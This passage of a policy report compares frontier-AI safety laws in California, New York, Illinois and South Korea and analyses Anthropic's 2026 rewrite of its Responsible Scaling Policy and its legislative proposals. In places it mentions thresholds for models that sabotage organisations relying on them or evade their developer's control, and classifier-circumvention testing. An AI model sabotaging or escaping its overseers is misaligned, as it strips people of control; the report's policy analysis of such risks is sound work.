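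A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could apparently relax a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. The law also sets no standard for the justification. When Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it argued that the affected risk was small, and that argument would probably have met the requirement.

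The small size of the fine is a further weakness. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, whereas the EU can fine the same company up to €15 million. For larger developers, the share is even smaller. A developer might commit several violations at once, but legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million in September, so they clearly did not mean the fines to be crippling. Damage to a company's reputation may matter more than the fine.

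### Reviewing the numbers

SB 53 has one procedure for reviewing the thresholds that companies write and another for reviewing those that the state sets. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", and no official has to approve the result.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that under the final version only the legislature can adopt an update, so any change to the $500 million or 10^26 threshold needs a new law. In its endorsement, Anthropic had instead wanted regulators to be able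 to update the rules as the technology changed. It accepted 10^26 as a starting point but warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models.

The privacy committee's staff said in September that the department could recommend criteria based on model capabilities. But the department must also consider

- whether a company can tell if the law will cover it before it trains or releases a model;
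- how simple that judgement is; and
- whether outsiders can verify it.

A capability test does poorly on all of these, as defenders of compute thresholds had argued, while compute and revenue do much better. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as the law's purposes allow. Legislators' instructions to the department therefore favour the existing measures, though they don't rule out a capability test.

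Under SB 53, the definition of a frontier model should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the revenue test should identify well-resourced companies. By that standard, the compute threshold should rise as leading developers train larger models, even if an older or cheaper model can still help somebody make a weapon. The committee's staff had also mentioned the argument that more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold.

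The legislature acknowledged the gap, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need another law. The July text would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature promptly after discovering such a danger. The enacted version lets the department decide whether to raise the matter in its yearly recommendations.

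## New York, Illinois and South Korea, 2025–2026

Two more American states have passed laws like SB 53. New York adopted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026. Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which also covers less advanced systems, took effect in January 2026. All three laws use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois also use revenue to decide which developers have heavier duties. South Korea has a single class of models above the threshold, which must also meet two conditions about the model itself.

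| | New York, as amended in 2026 | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage test | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Same as New York | At least 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology, and potential for widespread, significant effects on life, safety or basic rights |
| Duties of every covered developer | Publish basic facts about new models, report incidents within 72 hours, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Same, and no retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | Manage risks throughout the model's life, report incidents within 24 hours, send documentation to the ministry |
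| Escalation trigger | Revenue above $500 million | Same as New York | None in the law |
| Heavier duties | Publish and follow a safety framework | Same, and an independent audit every year from 2028 | None |
| Who sets capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | No requirement to set any |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

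### New York's bill of June 2025

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A "large developer" was a company that had trained such a model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

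Large developers had to publish a "safety and security protocol", SB 1047's name for the document, and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The ban could also cover a model kept in-house, because "deploy" included a company's own use of its model, except for training and testing.

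The bill also counted a smaller, distilled model as a frontier model if a developer had used a frontier model to train it, it had "similar or equivalent capabilities", and it cost more than $5 million in computing. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the price used earlier for SB 1047, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the general threshold. A large developer therefore could not have avoided the law by releasing only a small copy of its best model. For distilled models only, the bill brought back the comparison of capabilities that Wiener dropped from SB 1047.

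The rule would not have covered DeepSeek's distilled models. They were distilled from R1, which was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations and so did not count as a frontier model. A small company that spent $6 million distilling another company's frontier model would also have had no duties, because it had not spent $100 million on frontier models in total.

### What New York gave up

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with its sponsors. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that the text she signed did not yet contain the changes. Legislators introduced a replacement in January, and Hochul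 signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the June provisions with a text based on SB 53.

| | June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-size test | $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
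| Developers below that size | No duties | Basic duties |
| Distilled models | Covered if they cost over $5 million | No special rule |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Capability thresholds | Not mentioned | Developers describe their own |
| Published or recorded test results | Records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Published summaries |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

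The most important provision the amendments removed was the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The June text would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a release even if the developer's own protocol allowed it. Under the amended law, a developer that releases a model after alarming test results violates the law only if it has broken its framework or failed in a duty such as honest reporting.

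Basing the threshold on revenue instead of spending helps well-funded laboratories without products. If a company like Safe Superintelligence spent $300 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the June text would have imposed every duty on it. The amended text would impose only the basic duties until the company's revenue passed $500 million, and the law's fines for breaking those duties apply only to large developers.

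New York also gained from the exchange, because more companies now have some duties and large developers must explain how they set capability thresholds and assess the risks of using their models internally. The state went further than California in places. Under New York's law, a framework must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each subject, while under SB 53 it must describe how the developer "approaches" it. New York's wording gives the attorney general a better argument against a framework that mentions thresholds without specifying where they are set.

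A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will enforce some of the rules and may add reporting requirements. It could ask for more information about thresholds, but the law gives it no express power to set them or to change the compute and revenue figures.

In return for these concessions, companies got nearly the same coverage test in California and New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the laws' scopes identical, apart from qualifiers such as New York's exemption for academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the closer match may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. A developer can write one framework for both laws, but it must be detailed enough to satisfy New York's.

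### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's wording even more closely, with the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same revenue test and the same clause letting developers describe their own thresholds. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Reporting duties begin in January 2027, and the duties to write a framework and have it audited begin a year later.

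The audit requirement is new among the state laws. Each year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance with the section of the law that covers frameworks, model reports and honest statements. Whether a developer above the compute threshold needs an audit depends only on its revenue, not on its test results. A company that first exceeds the revenue threshold after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the requirement applies.

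The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary, although the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor's report must

- say whether the developer has "substantially complied";
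- explain any material departures from the requirements and how the developer can improve its compliance;
- assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority; and
- describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed.

The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

If a company's framework used Anthropic's limit for Claude Opus 4, it would accept an uplift of up to 2.8 times in a weapons-planning trial. If the company reported an uplift of 2.53, an auditor could check that it ran the trial, calculated the figure correctly, reported it honestly and applied the promised safeguards. These checks are useful because readers of a published summary can do hardly any of them. But the law sets no standard for the limit, so the auditor could not find the company in breach for setting it too high or running too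 small a trial.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audit does independently verify whether companies keep their commitments, but the companies still choose those commitments themselves.

Vague promises also leave an auditor with little to verify. If a framework commits a company only to "consider appropriate safeguards" after a worrying result, the minutes of one meeting might be enough to show compliance. California's July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have had auditors check whether a developer's protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions, but Illinois has no equivalent provision. An auditor could still refuse to certify compliance with a promise it cannot test. Because the developer must publish the report, a refusal would put some pressure on the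 developer to write clearer thresholds.

The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and to have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the delay until 2028 gives people time to develop the necessary expertise. The law doesn't specify what makes a threshold testable, but auditors' standards could partly fill that gap if auditors agree on an answer. California also passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026, a year after it dropped the audit requirement from SB 53.

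The annual audit required by Illinois's SB 315 may come months after a model's release, and release does not depend on a favourable report. A developer may comply with SB 315 by following a designated federal standard, but only if that standard requires equivalent audits.

### California's text or the companies' practice

New York and Illinois legislators took their threshold rules from California's text, so developers' practice influenced those rules only indirectly. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says SB 315 was "modeled after similar laws in California and New York". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that legislators replaced much of the bill's original text with the similar California law.

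The two versions of New York's RAISE Act support this account. Several leading developers had published capability thresholds by June 2025, but the first version did not mention them. Legislators added thresholds only when they adopted California's text. If the original drafters had worked directly from the companies' safety-level schemes, they would probably have included thresholds, which are the schemes' most distinctive feature.

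New York's law credits developers in a finding about industry best practice that is almost identical to SB 53's. It also repeats SB 53's finding that AI could improve "wildfire forecasting and prevention", although wildfires are a more pressing problem in California. New York therefore seems to have copied the acknowledgement along with the rules. Illinois included no such findings and did not mention the companies' earlier practice.

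When New York and Illinois copied California's law, they also copied the concessions California legislators made in September 2025. None of the three states requires a developer to plan its response to each threshold in advance, and all three use the narrower definition of cyber risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws have become a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in these states as well as elsewhere. If so, amendments made to win over opponents of California's bill now shape the rules for much of the industry.

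### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 and left the compute threshold to an enforcement decree. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* dates the start of both to 22 January 2026. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, explains that the safety duties for "high-performance" AI apply only if a system meets all three of these conditions:

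- its training took at least 10^26 operations in total;
- it represents state-of-the-art technology; and
- it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

Eichen and an English translation of the ministry's announcement give the compute threshold in operations "per second". This must be a mistake, because both also describe the figure as cumulative. A computer that fast would be a million times faster than the clusters in President Biden's 2023 order.

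The additional conditions narrow the law's coverage. South Korea's test leaves out every model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the law has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. A model can also leave the strict class when better ones overtake it, as under the EU's capability standard. The condition about effects is broad enough to include discrimination as well as weapons, but it requires a judgement about the model's potential.

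These duties do not depend on revenue, so a laboratory with no sales could have to meet all of them. South Korea separately requires foreign companies without a local address to appoint a representative there if their revenue or number of users exceeds certain thresholds.

The guidelines that Eichen describes are not legally binding. They call for developers to update their risk assessments every quarter and to keep the people who assess risks independent of the development, business and marketing teams. Plans to reduce risks should require stricter approval as the risk rises, and the developer should repeat the assessment afterwards. This stricter approval is the closest the Korean rules come to tiers, but each developer designs its own approval process, and a higher risk level brings no additional statutory duties. The ministry can order corrections, though it has promised not to impose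 fines for at least the first year.

The Ministry of Science and ICT acknowledged where it found the number. Its November 2025 announcement, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cited the American figure of 10^26 as an overseas regulatory trend and listed California's and the EU's thresholds for comparison. California's enacted law, SB 53, was probably not the original source, because the ministry's September draft already contained the figure, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Hearings on that draft were due to begin weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

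The ministry did not mention developers' safety-level schemes. Korean officials certainly knew of them, since their government had co-hosted the Seoul summit. Yet the Korean rules do not require developers to define capability thresholds or to stop at them. Stricter approval for greater risks is common in corporate risk management, so it is poor evidence that South Korea borrowed from Anthropic or any other developer.

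## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy and the laws that now bind developers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the oldest of the company policies that the law draws on, and dropped its best-known promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits it to delaying a model in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing.

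### Separate plans for Anthropic and the industry

The new policy centres on a table with four capability thresholds. For each, Anthropic says what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
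| Help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 | Extend such safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| Commit sabotage, inside an organisation that relies on it, that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities, monitoring and risk | Make a strong argument that the model will not do this |
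| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, especially in AI | Research much stronger security, log all critical AI development and examine models for dangerous tendencies | Make strong arguments that no user, thief or employee could cause a catastrophe with the model, and that it will not cause one by itself |

The last two columns differ most in the bottom row. Anthropic recommends protection against the best-resourced states but commits mainly to research and monitoring, because it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees" about models this advanced.

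The numbered levels now have a smaller role. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for the safeguards on its existing models, but it no longer plans to define higher levels by lists of required controls, an approach it calls "overly rigid". Instead, it asks for a convincing argument that the risk is low. It concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as convincing, and would like outside bodies to judge.

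### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic's case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors, must approve the report.

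The policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the research threshold in the last row) and if the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic said in February that none of its models yet required a review.

The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic sets and grades itself. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers, one that found at least as much as all the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the reward programme's results from April to September. The goal is more specific than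 most of what SB 53 requires of a framework, but missing it would have had no set consequence.

The Roadmap also shows legislation influencing a developer's scheme in turn. Anthropic said its non-binding public targets drew on the transparency approach it had been promoting for AI laws.

### What remains of the pause

The promises to delay apply only if Anthropic has a highly capable model or will soon have one. The policy states the first two cases below, and the last two follow from them.

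| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make strong safety arguments | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| At least one has such a model, or is close, and cannot make a strong safety argument | No promised delay |
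| Too little evidence to tell | No promised delay |

Neither promise would apply to a model that could help design a new pathogen but could not greatly speed up research. Anthropic would still be committed to the safeguards in its own plan, but it would not have promised to wait until they were good enough.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* summarised the change as a decision not to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The summary is accurate when the competitor is careless, but not when every such competitor has strong safeguards. Version 2.2 had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, and version 3.0 made this exception the normal rule.

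### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave three further reasons.

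- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.
- **Politics.** It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. The US government had instead come to favour competitiveness and growth.
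- **Feasibility.** RAND, a research organisation, had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic thought that the safeguards at its own higher levels might likewise be impossible for one company.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. This difficulty is a weak reason for dropping the pause, because the old policy already required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold when in doubt. Claude Opus 4 received ASL-3 safeguards for that reason. The ambiguity matters mainly as part of the argument about acting alone, because it made it harder to persuade other companies and governments.

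Anthropic also acknowledged that it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 loosely, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose, and it changed the promise openly instead.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company for this candour but argued that it had still broken promises people relied on. He thought this would make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another's commitments. He also reported that Holden Karnofsky, who had advocated the changes and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, considered the strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

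The text of RSP v3 still contains dated reporting duties and the two promises to delay, so Mowshowitz went too far when he wrote in a second post that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment" because Anthropic can change the policy at any time. Anthropic could change the old policy too. But readers could compare the old policy's list of controls with what the company had done, whereas whether an argument is "strong" is largely a matter of opinion, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make that judgment.

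Mowshowitz also cited a test from Peter Wildeford, another AI policy commentator. Under this test, Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company does not meet the standards it recommends for everyone, at least while it is ahead. The first promise to delay partly meets this test, but it applies only when there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, which Anthropic will seldom have.

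### Moving the research threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and by July it had written that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review, and narrowed the second weapons threshold to models that can replace the few world-leading specialists otherwise needed for a new weapon.

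The research threshold caused most of the difficulty. As written in February, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that it meant progress. Its example is a year in which computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

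Version 3.1 compared actual progress with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress to a threefold gain a year, but AI researchers kept it at ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two years of threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9), so progress would be twice as fast as without AI, even though it was no faster than before the shortage. Under the April text, this could have counted as crossing the threshold.

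Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ruled it out. Progress must now also be twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, so in this example the company would need an 81-fold gain. It can also cross the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement in AI, but admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

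METR, an outside reviewer with access to Anthropic's data, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It could not determine whether those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but thought it plausible that they had.

Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the company's filing for its stock market listing, reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy has allowed Anthropic since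 April to count expected as well as observed progress. A statute that attached duties to individual models would have needed a rule for this case.

### A delay without a promise

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay training its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says more narrowly that the company postponed some launches because its safeguards against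 misuse were not strong enough.

Anthropic therefore did much of what its old policy had promised, nine months after dropping that commitment. Amodei did not say that the policy required the delay. He said that American developers were rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic lacked the clear lead that would have triggered its first promise. He still called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable".

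The delay is evidence that Anthropic would let some things interfere with its business plans. It is weaker evidence of how the company would behave under more pressure, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could have chosen not to delay at all.

### A separate document for the law

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements, and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the framework covers

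- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and
- sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them.

The framework sorts models into tiers by their capabilities in these areas and describes Anthropic's safeguards, its protection of model weights and its response to incidents. The announcement does not give the thresholds between the tiers.

The compliance framework is broader than the voluntary policy on some subjects. The RSP's 2026 table has no threshold for cyberattacks or for radiological and nuclear weapons. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention models that speed up AI research, so California does not clearly require a developer to have the threshold that Anthropic declared it had met in November.

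The two documents also define catastrophe differently. Version 3.0 of the RSP uses the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents. California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Keeping the compliance framework separate from the voluntary policy matters legally because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but does not make every other safety promise binding. Anthropic had said in its announcement that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. It later dropped its own pause promise publicly and explained the decision at length, but did so as a change to a voluntary policy. Even if the compliance framework had contained the same promise, Anthropic could probably have removed it by publishing a justification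 like the one it gave in February.

The EU's Code of Practice is stricter here because it bars signatories from continuing while the risks are unacceptable, whatever their competitors do. Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, so rewriting the RSP did not free it from that rule.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute involving OpenAI shows what it would take to enforce a developer's self-written threshold. In early 2026 The Midas Project, an advocacy group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own policy required. The allegation is not a finding by a court or regulator.

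To prove such a case under SB 53, California's Attorney General would have to show that the safeguard was part of the framework in force at the time, that the model met the condition for it, and that the company had not applied it. The second point is the hardest to prove because developers sometimes apply safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, without finding that a model has crossed a threshold. If a company did this but left out one of the listed safeguards, it could argue that it never had to apply them all. A framework can prevent this argument by stating that a precautionary decision creates the same obligations as a confirmed crossing, but SB 53 does not require developers to include such a statement.

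### Would fixed levels in law have lasted?

If a legislature had copied Anthropic's levels into a statute, some would have quickly become outdated. In 2023 Anthropic treated a limited ability of models to copy themselves and survive on their own as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards, but a year later it decided that this ability did not need them. A law based on the first version would have required these expensive safeguards until legislators amended it. The research threshold changed three times between February and July 2026, faster than most legislatures can pass a bill. The upper levels would have been even less suitable for a statute, because Anthropic never finished writing the ASL-4 safeguards and later concluded that some of its higher requirements might be impossible to meet.

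The level for basic weapons assistance has changed much less. Its 2026 description is close to the one in version 2.2, and Anthropic still promises safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. A statute could have set that level and put the burden of proof on developers, as the RSP did, so that doubtful test results led to stronger safeguards instead of a dispute. It would have needed to specify the result the safeguards must achieve rather than the methods, because the best methods of blocking dangerous answers keep changing.

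A legal duty to pause would also have partly answered Anthropic's main objection to its own promise, which was that it would have to stop while its competitors carried on. A statute would have stopped those competitors too, though only where it applied. Anthropic would have needed a majority of legislators to release it from the duty, whereas in February 2026 it needed only its own board.

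## What developers asked legislators to cover, 2025–2026

Anthropic's rewritten policy lists many things that every leading developer should do, and only a law could make the others do them. Between July 2025 and October 2026, the company published two proposals for such a law and circulated a draft bill in Congress. OpenAI also made proposals. Both companies test what their models can do to choose safeguards for them. But Anthropic asked legislators to use compute, revenue and spending to decide which developers to regulate, while OpenAI asked for rules based on capability without saying how a law should measure it.

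### July 2025: revenue or spending

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework and certify that they were following it. A law would identify these developers by some combination of computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, annual revenue and R&D. Evaluation performance is a measure of capability, but Anthropic gave example figures only for company size: around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in R&D or capital spending. It had discussed these figures internally, and it asked start-ups what the thresholds should be.

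With the spending alternative, a law could cover a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing. California Assembly staff left it out when they borrowed the revenue figure for SB 53.

Anthropic compared the document its proposed law would require to its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and to similar policies at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It wanted a law partly so that companies could not stop publishing these documents as their models became more powerful. The law would not have stopped them from removing particular promises, such as the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped seven months later.

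### June 2026: compute and size together

By the following summer Anthropic no longer thought disclosure was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* it pointed out that Claude Mythos Preview, one of its models, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that year, and it asked for governments to have the authority to block or deter dangerous releases. The accompanying Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026), would apply to a developer that

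- trains models with more than 10^25 operations; and
- earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D.

The revenue figure is five times the 2025 example and the same as SB 53's, but Anthropic would count only revenue derived from AI, while California counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates. A carmaker with $50 billion in sales that trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a large frontier developer in California, but it would fall outside Anthropic's test unless it also earned a lot from AI or spent a lot on it. The narrower measure is closer to the activity that worries legislators, but it is harder to audit because somebody has to decide, for example, how much of a search engine's advertising revenue comes from AI. That decision would not affect whether the biggest technology companies are covered.

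The compute threshold in Anthropic's framework is 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's and a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The lower threshold mainly adds rich companies somewhat behind the frontier. A developer with $2 billion in AI revenue whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations has no duties under SB 53 but would have all the duties in Anthropic's framework. The lower threshold also covers more of the smaller models that large developers release. A model distilled with less than 10^25 operations would still be exempt from most of the rules, but the developer's six-monthly risk report would have to include every model it offers to outsiders.

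A developer must meet both conditions, so the test leaves out cheap models. DeepSeek's V3, for example, would not have brought DeepSeek under the test, however high the company's revenue.

### Why not capability?

Anthropic presents its numbers as a stand-in for capability. The framework is meant for models that could pose catastrophic risks, and the numbers reflect the company's current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs. Anthropic concedes that this amount may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense, but it doesn't say what such a threshold would look like. In the meantime, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

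Anthropic had given more reasons in 2025, when it said it wanted to spare start-ups and small developers whose models posed little risk. It also said that government, industry and academics would need months or years to agree on evaluation methods, and that the methods went out of date within months. When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic praised the law for similar reasons, saying it left developers flexibility and exempted smaller companies.

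The argument for sparing small companies holds as long as dangerous models are expensive to train, which critics of compute thresholds doubt. The argument about evaluations is a good reason not to write a particular test into a statute. It has become less convincing as a general objection to basing legal requirements on capability, because under the June 2026 framework an evaluator's findings could be grounds for blocking a model. Tests that can support such a decision are presumably good enough for some legal purposes, though not necessarily for deciding whom a law covers.

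Anthropic's proposal would require a covered developer to publish a system card for a new model that is materially more capable than the developer's earlier covered models in any of four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated R&D. The developer would also have to publish one for a new model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. Version 2.2 of the RSP used much the same comparison to decide when a model needed a full assessment.

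The most serious consequences would depend on a model's risk. One option Anthropic offered legislators was an agency that could seek fines or a ban on further releases if the developer's own assessment or an outside evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. Like the company's 2025 policy, the framework basically uses an input proxy to identify models and evidence about those models to decide what happens next, but it would not put a list of capability levels into law.

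Anthropic's proposed framework would require more outside review than the company's own policy, which requires it only in narrow circumstances. Under the framework, every covered developer would have to engage an independent evaluator regularly, show it unredacted reports and the most capable models, and leave it largely free to publish its disagreements.

### The draft bill of October 2026

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill would require covered developers to write safety frameworks, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department (Business Today, *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*). *Anthropic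 Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill as putting the June framework into legal form and gives that framework's size tests for which developers would be covered.

The power to stop a model changed a good deal between the two documents.

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping a model | A significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards, or missing or inadequate evaluations | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
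| Who decides | Left open: the agency itself, or a court at its request | A federal judge in Washington, at the request of the Commerce Department |
| Internal use | Not clearly included | A court can halt it |
| Outside evaluators | Possibly licensed, rated and randomly assigned by government | Registered with the Commerce Department and paid by the developer |
| State laws | Override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

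CNA reports that the draft requires the danger to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and bars every other federal agency from suspending a model.

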